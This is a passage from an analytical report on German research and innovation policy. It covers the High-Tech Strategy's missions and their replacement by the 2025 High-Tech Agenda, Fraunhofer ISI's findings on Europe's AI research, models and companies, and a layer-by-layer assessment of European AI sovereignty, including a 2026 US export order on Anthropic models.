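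The institute developed a toolbox to help officials measure a mission's effects. They first map the problem and the people involved, then list the mission's instruments and trace how each is supposed to contribute to the goal. When the institute tried the toolbox on the cancer mission, it found that some of the goals were vague or had no numbers (Fraunhofer ISI, *Gesellschaftliche Herausforderungen überwinden*, 2022). The trial dealt mainly with how officials had formulated and designed the mission, so it could not show whether fewer people fell ill. *From High-Tech Strategy to High-Tech Agenda Germany* (Wittmann, Weiblen and colleagues, 2026) reports that no edition of the strategy has been comprehensively evaluated in twenty years, and that the institute's review of the strategy's first decade, completed in 2017, remains unpublished.

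Roth and colleagues advised the government to run fewer missions and to staff and fund them properly. The government could move responsibility up to state secretaries or the Chancellery, or out to an agency. They also suggested a joint budget for each mission, since ministries cooperate more readily when they don't have to give up their own funds.

### The mission to put AI to use

The AI mission was called "Putting artificial intelligence into practical application". The title gives a direction but does not specify who should use AI, for what, how widely or by when. The strategy placed the mission under Germany's technological base rather than among the challenges facing society. Officials had thus started with a technology and looked for uses, the reverse of how a mission is supposed to work.

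Wittmann and colleagues classed the AI mission as an accelerator of the second type, because the technology was already chosen and the task was to spread it. They acknowledge in a footnote that this type departs from the usual idea that missions are open to different technologies. AI was not one of the four missions the institute studied in depth, because it could interact with so many other missions that its own effects would have been hard to isolate.

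It is unclear which ministries took part, because government documents listed four and the strategy's website listed seven. Roth and colleagues think some such discrepancies reflect changing priorities and others reflect weak commitment.

Most of the practical work ran under a separate national AI strategy, which the government adopted in November 2018. The government promised 3 billion euros for it up to 2025 and later raised this to 5 billion. The strategy funded research centres, at least 100 additional AI professorships and help for smaller companies that wanted to apply research results. The research ministry also launched four AI service centres to give universities and companies more computing power, as BMBF's *Artificial Intelligence* describes. Since the AI strategy would have existed anyway, it is hard to tell what the mission added.

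Parts of this programme were easy to measure, such as the number of new professorships, though these were hard to fill. *KI-Forschung in Deutschland* (2020), from the digital industry association Bitkom, called the path to them difficult and argued that Germany needed more than extra professors to compete at the top level. Appointing a hundred new professors also does not prove that any factory or hospital has begun to use AI.

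A better measure would have been the share of companies and public bodies using AI for specified purposes, with a 2018 baseline and a 2025 target. Even then, it would have been hard to attribute any increase to the mission, because companies around the world adopted AI after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, whatever their governments' research policies. An evaluator would have had to plan from the start to compare supported companies with similar unsupported ones.

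### From missions back to key technologies

The Future Strategy of 2023 replaced the twelve missions with six broad mission areas. It also created mission teams to bring ministries together, but these achieved less than the government had hoped. The coalition collapsed at the end of 2024.

The High-Tech Agenda Germany, adopted in July 2025, gave up missions as its main structure. It lists six key technologies: AI, microelectronics, quantum technology, biotechnology, climate-neutral energy (including nuclear fusion) and climate-neutral transport. It adds five research fields, including health and security, and nine "levers", such as cutting bureaucracy and finding new sources of finance.

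Wittmann and colleagues (2026) offer three possible reasons for the change. Missions had proved difficult to carry out, political debate had turned towards growth and competitiveness, and Bavaria had adopted its own technology-based agenda in 2019. The CSU, Bavaria's governing party, took over the federal research ministry in 2025. The Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation had recommended keeping the mission approach.

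Some of the mission-oriented approach survives, though more in the working methods than in the goals. Health and sustainability remain on the list, but as research fields whose purpose the Agenda does not clearly define. The government has promised a roadmap for each key technology and comprehensive monitoring, which the expert commission had requested for years and which most of the missions lacked. It has also promised to involve the federal states, which had little part in earlier editions. Fraunhofer ISI's *Roadmapping and subnational involvement in mission-oriented policies* studies 23 examples of how this can work.

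Funding remains a weakness, because the strategy has never had its own budget and consists of whatever programmes the ministries assign to it. The Agenda reportedly amounts to 18 billion euros for 2025 to 2029, whereas the government reported 17.4 billion for 2017 alone, evidently because officials counted different things. Parliament's budget committee has imposed stricter controls than those in the strategy. It blocked part of the research ministry's money until January 2026, then released 569 million euros but continued to demand changes to some initiatives, including their milestones.

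The government presented the six roadmaps, with goals and development paths for each field, on 20 May 2026 (CGTN, 2026). The Agenda had already set a numerical target for AI, which the 2018 mission lacked. By 2030, Germany is to generate 10 percent of its economic output with the help of AI. Measured progress toward this target will depend on how such output is defined. If an engineering firm uses a chatbot to write its letters, a statistician could count all of its output as AI-based, or almost none.

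The ambition has also grown from using AI to making it. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger said in Bionity's *German government publishes technology roadmaps for six key technologies* that Germany must "not only make broad use of AI, but also develop it ourselves". According to High-Tech Agenda Germany's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government plans more computing capacity, free training data, open-source solutions and a research programme for software engineering. High-Tech Agenda Germany (2026) has published a 32-page list that matches the states' AI measures to the Agenda's goals. One entry is a network at the technical university in Wildau that organises an AI conference. The institute recommended this kind of public inventory for missions. So far the list mostly shows what the states were doing anyway, and it will only help if governments change or drop measures that contribute little.

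### A hospital that could buy now or wait

When the roadmaps appeared, Fraunhofer's executive board welcomed the concentration on key technologies and, in the same statement, called for a more mission-oriented policy that systematically includes technological sovereignty. The two are difficult to combine because a mission starts from a problem and leaves the technology open, while a sovereignty policy starts from a technology and the question of whether Europe can obtain it without one-sided structural dependency.

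Suppose hospitals miss too many lung tumours on their scans. A mission would set a target for reducing that number and leave open whether AI, more radiologists or earlier screening is the best way to reach it. Now suppose an American AI system is available immediately and would find 500 tumours a year that doctors overlook, while a European system of equal quality would be ready in four years. Waiting for the European system would mean missing 2,000 tumours, so anyone responsible for the mission would buy the American one.

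An analyst of sovereignty would first ask what happens if the supplier withdraws. In the early years, a withdrawal would have little effect, because radiologists could still read the scans themselves. After ten years, hospitals may have trained fewer radiologists and built their routines around the software, so they would find it hard to work without it. Even then, Europe would not need its own system if several dependable countries offered comparable ones and hospitals could switch between them.

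Under both aims, the hospital can therefore buy now if it stores its scans in standard formats, keeps enough radiologists, and insists on a contract that lets it change supplier. Europe can fund its own system in the meantime. Meeting these conditions costs money, and the seller may refuse some of them, but they avoid most of the conflict between the two aims.

The conflict returns if the European developer needs hospitals as its first customers. In that case, each hospital that buys an American system makes the European one less likely to succeed. A government would have to decide how many missed tumours it will accept for the sake of later independence. A mission target would not help it decide because it leaves out dependence, nor would the institute's sovereignty test, which does not cover the effect on patients.

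German policy has tended to blur the difference. The Future Strategy made technological sovereignty a mission area in its own right, although Edler and colleagues regard sovereignty as a means to competitiveness and social change. The 2018 AI mission, by contrast, could have met the goal in its title while leaving the country more dependent, if every German company had adopted American AI. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, summarises the Agenda as questions about where Germany should lead, how it can stay competitive and how it can remain sovereign, none of which starts from a problem such as missed tumours.

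### Did Germany prove the critics right?

Economists such as Magnus Henrekson, Christian Sandström and Mikael Stenkula, who edited *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (2024), doubt that governments know enough to choose good missions, and they expect interest groups to influence the choice. The German process offered little protection against either problem. The coalition parties set the priorities in their coalition agreements, the research ministry wrote the first draft, and the strategy's advisory board began work only after the government had chosen. The expert commission had been asking for transparent selection criteria since 2008.

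The institute did not measure results, so its work cannot show whether the choices were bad. The risk of a bad choice is greatest where the state chooses the solution as well as the problem. For example, the state bank KfW lent about 600 million euros for a battery cell factory planned by the Swedish company Northvolt, which went bankrupt in March 2025. The loan was not part of the High-Tech Strategy, but it served the same aim as the battery mission. This objection applies at least as much to a strategy built on six key technologies as to one built on missions.

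The complaint that goals are vague is largely true of Germany, with exceptions such as the circular economy. It is also the easiest complaint to address on paper, but in practice ministries have a reason to prefer vague goals, since nobody can hold them to account for missing them.

Relabelling is the best-documented of the three criticisms. Most topics have appeared in every edition since 2006, and Wittmann and colleagues describe how established programmes continue under new labels. They see an advantage in this, because researchers and companies can rely on stable support, but ministries rarely end anything. The same happens outside missions. Biotechnology and fusion were already key technologies in 2006 and were named key technologies again in 2025.

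*Putting mission-oriented innovation policies to work* (Roth, Wittmann and colleagues, 2022) found "considerable problems" in carrying out the twelve missions. Defenders can reply that Germany never really tried the approach, since the missions had neither their own money nor authority over other ministries. Critics can answer that coalition governments with independent ministries will always behave like this, and that a policy that depends on exceptional coordination suits Germany poorly. The cancer mission gives the defenders some support, because a dedicated unit improved cooperation, but it also needed the least coordination because it was mainly about research. A fairer trial would give one transformer mission, such as clean mobility, its own budget and a leader who can overrule ministries.

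## What the institute finds and advises on AI

Germany now aims to develop AI as well as use it, which raises the question of how much of its own AI Europe can make. Fraunhofer ISI's most detailed answer is *Wege zur Stärkung der Forschung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Europa* (Weber, Dachs and colleagues, 2026), a study written with the Austrian Institute of Technology and published in February 2026. It measures Europe's position in AI and advises Germany and the EU on how to respond. EFI, the German government's expert commission, ordered the study but had no influence on its contents.

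### Measuring the AI stack

AI depends on a stack of layers, from chips and data centres through data and models to applications. Weber and colleagues extended this stack to include education, research funding, industrial and competition policy, and regulation, because a lack of skilled people or legal certainty can hold back AI as much as a lack of chips. They built on a 2025 working paper from the institute, *Exploring an Innovation Policy for Public Artificial Intelligence* by Schwäbe, Hummler and Blind, which connects the technical layers with the organisations behind them. Public AI usually means AI that governments or non-profit groups build or fund for general use, under public rather than commercial control.

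To measure research, Weber and colleagues searched the publication database Scopus for keywords from 18 fields of AI. These included older, rule-based methods, so that enthusiasm for chatbots would not determine the result. They counted a paper with authors in several countries once for each country. For models, they used a list of notable machine-learning models from the research group Epoch AI, whose criteria include 1,000 citations and training costs above a million dollars. They took company data mainly from the commercial database Crunchbase. They also studied AI policy in eight countries, including France, Britain, the United States and China, and held two online workshops with experts in 2025.

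| | China | United States | EU | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024 | 126,784 | 52,821 | 63,122 | 14,415 |
| Publications on generative AI, 2024 | 10,982 | 8,936 | 7,378 | 1,935 |
| Notable new models, 2024 | 15 | 40 | 3 (all of Europe) | not listed |
| International AI patent applications, 2020–2022 | 8,350 | 8,915 | 4,706 | 1,709 |
| AI companies, early 2025 | 4,500 | 21,719 | 9,709 | 1,980 |
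| Generative AI companies, early 2025 | no data | 1,031 | 280 | 62 |

The publication counts don't measure quality, since a routine paper counts as much as a landmark. Researchers normally correct for this with citations, but most AI papers are too recent to have been cited much, and the full database ran only to 2022. The counts do show where researchers put their effort. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, made up about 17 percent of American AI papers in 2024 and 12 percent of European ones. Germany had 13 percent and ranked fifth in the world, so its researchers had not missed the trend.

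### Many papers, few models

The EU published more AI papers than the United States, yet all of Europe produced only three notable models in 2024. Europe and the United States had been level in model development until about 2012. That year, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton showed how well a large neural network could recognise images, and the United States moved ahead.

The European total also overstates the EU's position, because it includes Britain. Weber and colleagues counted 102 notable models with British participation between 2016 and 2024, 48 with French and 24 with German. France took part in 31 of its 48 in the last three years of that period, while Germany took part in only 8 of its 24.

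A few researchers can write an important paper, but training a large model takes capital, computing power and a company willing to risk both. In 2024, private investors put about 109 billion dollars into AI in the United States and about 12 billion in Europe outside Britain, including around 2 billion in Germany. German researchers also struggle to turn results into products, and start-ups that succeed find too little capital to grow.

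Computing power alone does not explain the gap. Italy has the largest supercomputing capacity in the EU, more than twice Germany's, and publishes more AI papers than France, but it took part in none of the notable models. Weber and colleagues therefore call the role of computing power unclear. France's success with the start-up Mistral suggests that having a company determined to build models matters at least as much as computing power.

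Patent data suggest that different kinds of companies develop AI in Germany than in the United States and China. Siemens and Bosch file the most AI patents in Germany, but AI accounts for only 8 and 5 percent of their applications, respectively. In the United States and China, many small companies file patents on almost nothing else. The EU's share of AI patents fell from 19 percent in 2010–2012 to 15 percent in 2020–2022, while China's rose from 5 to 27 percent. These figures end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so they cover little of the work on generative AI.

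The company figures are the least reliable, because Crunchbase covers its American home market best and the figure for China comes from a Chinese ministry. But coverage errors are unlikely to explain all of the American lead of almost four to one in generative AI companies.

### Dependence, at least for now

Weber and colleagues conclude that neither Germany nor Europe is currently among the leaders in the basic technologies of AI, including foundation models, the large general models on which others build applications. Europe has too few rich technology companies, and the American ones are growing too fast for it to catch up. Weber and colleagues also think it unlikely that European governments would close their markets or pay the enormous subsidies that a serious attempt to catch up might require. They therefore think strategic dependencies will remain, despite exceptions such as Mistral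 and the Dutch chip machine maker ASML.

EFI's *Report on Research, Innovation and Technological Performance in Germany* (2026) also rates Germany as weak in AI, more in turning research into inventions than in research itself, but its goals are more ambitious. The commission wants Germany and Europe to catch up with the United States and China, and proposes that the EU provide 10 to 15 percent of the world's computing power within five years. The target is steep because the world total keeps growing. If Europe had 5 percent today and world capacity doubled every year, Europe would need 64 times its present capacity to reach 10 percent in five years.

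### What Europe should do instead

Weber and colleagues want European countries to build computing centres together, because none can match American or Chinese spending on its own. The EU has offered to co-finance up to five AI gigafactories, each with at least 100,000 graphics processors for training AI models. So far, individual countries' projects have competed for such funding. Weber and colleagues ask whether the gigafactories should have been joint projects from the start.

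The institute's researchers also advise Germany to concentrate on using AI in industries where the country is already strong, such as mechanical engineering and health care. They expect general language models to become a commodity, like internet access, so that the profits go to whoever adapts them best. Aleph Alpha, a start-up in Heidelberg, stopped competing with OpenAI on language models in 2024 and began to adapt existing tools for industry and public administration. Governments can help by being early customers, as Britain and Estonia have tried to be.

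Specialised models need specialised data, which German hospitals, companies and public authorities mostly keep to themselves, partly because they interpret data protection law very cautiously. Weber and colleagues recommend shared data platforms and data trustees, which are neutral bodies that manage access on behalf of the owners. EFI goes further and recommends amending the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to make it easier to train foundation models.

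In its advice on trustworthy AI, Fraunhofer ISI finds no empirical proof that the EU's AI Act slows innovation, but it finds that many companies do not know how to comply because the technical standards are unfinished. It therefore recommends that public programmes that introduce AI include researchers who document what was needed to comply, so that others can follow the same steps. If this works, reliability could become a selling point for AI in factories and hospitals, where mistakes are expensive.

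They favor open-source models as a way to reduce dependence without having to win the AI race. They argue that freely available algorithms helped China catch up with the United States, and that outsiders can inspect open models more easily. But Kristian Kersting, a professor of machine learning whom they quote, put the EU's budget for such models at only about 50 million euros. EFI wants the German government to fund a European open-source foundation model that companies would develop together, with the EU and its member states as long-term customers. Developers need guaranteed customers because a model soon becomes obsolete unless they keep improving it.

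Weber and colleagues want Germany to fund research beyond generative AI. Candidates include hybrid AI, which combines learning with explicit rules, and embodied AI, which acts in the physical world through robots. ChatGPT showed that the field advances in leaps, and they hope Europe can be ready for the next one.

Much of this advice is based on the judgement of the workshop experts. The country studies describe what other governments are trying, but they rarely show what worked. Weber and colleagues also considered whether AI policy should become a mission. They think closer coordination would help, but that the technology is too unpredictable for the clearly defined goals that missions depend on.

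### The sovereignty test, layer by layer

The study does not apply the institute's four-step sovereignty test to AI, so the judgements below are inferences from its figures and from events in 2026. AI is critical to the state, society and the economy, and the test is again applied to the EU as a whole. The remaining question is whether Europe has the necessary abilities itself or secure access to those of others, and the answer differs by layer.

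Europe fails the test on AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, leads the market, its main rivals are American or Chinese, and factories in Taiwan make most of the best chips. Europe could not replace these suppliers for many years. The Taiwanese factories also depend on Europe for ASML's machines, but withholding those machines would hurt Taiwan first, so it would be a poorly targeted response to an American export ban.

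Computing is more promising, since European companies can build and run data centres once they have the chips. A foreign government that stops further deliveries cannot easily take back processors already installed in Europe. But Europe's shortage is large. In November 2024, the supercomputers of EU countries on the Top500 list had a combined capacity of about 2.5 million teraflops, a measure of calculating speed, compared with almost 6.5 million in the United States. The list also leaves out many private data centres, where American companies have invested most heavily.

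Germany's cooperation with Nvidia, announced on 19 October 2026, helps with computing but not with chips. According to *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026), the partners reportedly plan to invest at least a hundred million euros to bring Nvidia chips to Germany, with Siemens and Deutsche Telekom taking part. Companies would use the chips for model training, industrial applications and robotics, and are supposed to keep control of their data.

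Björn Ommer, an AI researcher in Munich, considers the cooperation a necessary interim solution, provided that Europe develops alternative suppliers. He argues that without good chips, Europe would also lose the chance to develop its own AI systems. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, thinks the sum is far too small and warns against confusing the partnership with sovereignty. He also doubts that computing power is Europe's main problem and puts capital, entrepreneurship and better conditions for business first, a view that the contrast between France and Italy supports.

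Access to the best models proved insecure in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the American company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). The ban applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the broadcaster DW, the company switched the models off for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

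An interruption of less than three weeks is too short to count as a structural dependency under the institute's definition, which starts at about six months, but it is strong evidence about the supplier country. A European company could protect itself against Anthropic's prices or technical failures by also using OpenAI or Google, but this would not protect it against a government with power over all three.

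### What open weights protect against

Open-weight models are the best available protection against such an order, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own computers. Nobody can switch off a copy in a German data centre. But the best of these models are Chinese, and their developers or the Chinese government could decide not to release the next version.

A company that had relied on open-weight models would keep its old model while competitors moved on to better ones, so its loss would be gradual rather than sudden. An old model may be good enough for sorting invoices for years, but it could become inadequate within months for defending a network against attackers who use the latest AI. Europe gains time to find or build a successor, but only if it has the people and computers to do so. Maintaining that capacity is the strongest reason to train European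 models even if they are not the best in the world.

Edler's condition that technology must fit European values also matters here. Ermisch (2026) points out in *AI made in Germany* that users of the Chinese model DeepSeek cannot know what its developers may have censored, because the developers have not published the training data. Companies can retrain an open-weight model to correct the faults they notice, but they may miss others.

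The German model Soofi S is an attempt to solve both problems. Six research institutes and two start-ups developed it as a non-commercial project, which brings it close to the idea of public AI. From March 2026 they trained it in Deutsche Telekom's data centre in Munich on 27 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words and code). Ermisch reports that it beat similar models on German-language tasks and that its weights, methods and training data are public. In October, however, Glauner and colleagues still described the project's model as forthcoming.

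Soofi S shows that Germany has people who can build a language model from scratch, but not that it can keep up with the leaders. The developers used up to 1,024 graphics processors, about one percent of what a single gigafactory is meant to have. Jörg Bienert, whose organisation coordinates the project, called the June order a wake-up call. He has an interest in promoting the model, but the order did strengthen his case.

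### Applications and the next wave

Europe does best in applications, where its engineering and medical companies know their customers and own valuable data. Even there, many companies feel dependent. In September 2025 the economic research institute ZEW surveyed about 1,100 German companies. According to ZEW's *Digital Sovereignty*, 47 percent of those in the information economy and 31 percent of manufacturers reported a strong dependence on non-European suppliers for software and applications. More than one in three information-economy companies and about one in four manufacturers reported the same for generative AI, six percentage points more than in 2024. These figures measure perceptions, and ZEW warns that small companies may overlook their dependencies.

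An application built in Europe is only as secure as the model it runs on. A machine maker whose maintenance software works with only one American model depends on that model as much as a company that uses it directly. If the machine maker can switch to an open-weight model with a small loss of quality, it passes the test for technology sovereignty. The advice to concentrate on applications is therefore sound only if companies try a second model before they need it.

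The June order also casts doubt on the idea that foundation models will become a commodity. If all models were interchangeable, losing the newest ones would hardly matter. Models may already be interchangeable for routine tasks, but companies that need the strongest ones still have few suppliers.

The bet on a next wave looks riskier than it did when Weber and colleagues held their workshops. They advised politicians to prepare for the AI bubble to burst, but generative models kept improving rapidly in 2026 and no other approach displaced them. A successor may still come, but it may build on generative AI, as hybrid and embodied systems already do, and that would favour the companies that lead now.

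Even with a breakthrough in a European laboratory, Europe could fall behind again unless its start-ups can find capital and grow across the single market. Europe was level with the United States when the last wave began, and fell behind although its researchers kept publishing. EFI therefore supports a uniform EU legal form for companies, the "28th regime", which would spare start-ups some of the differences between 27 national systems. This may improve Europe's chances in the next wave as much as another research programme would.
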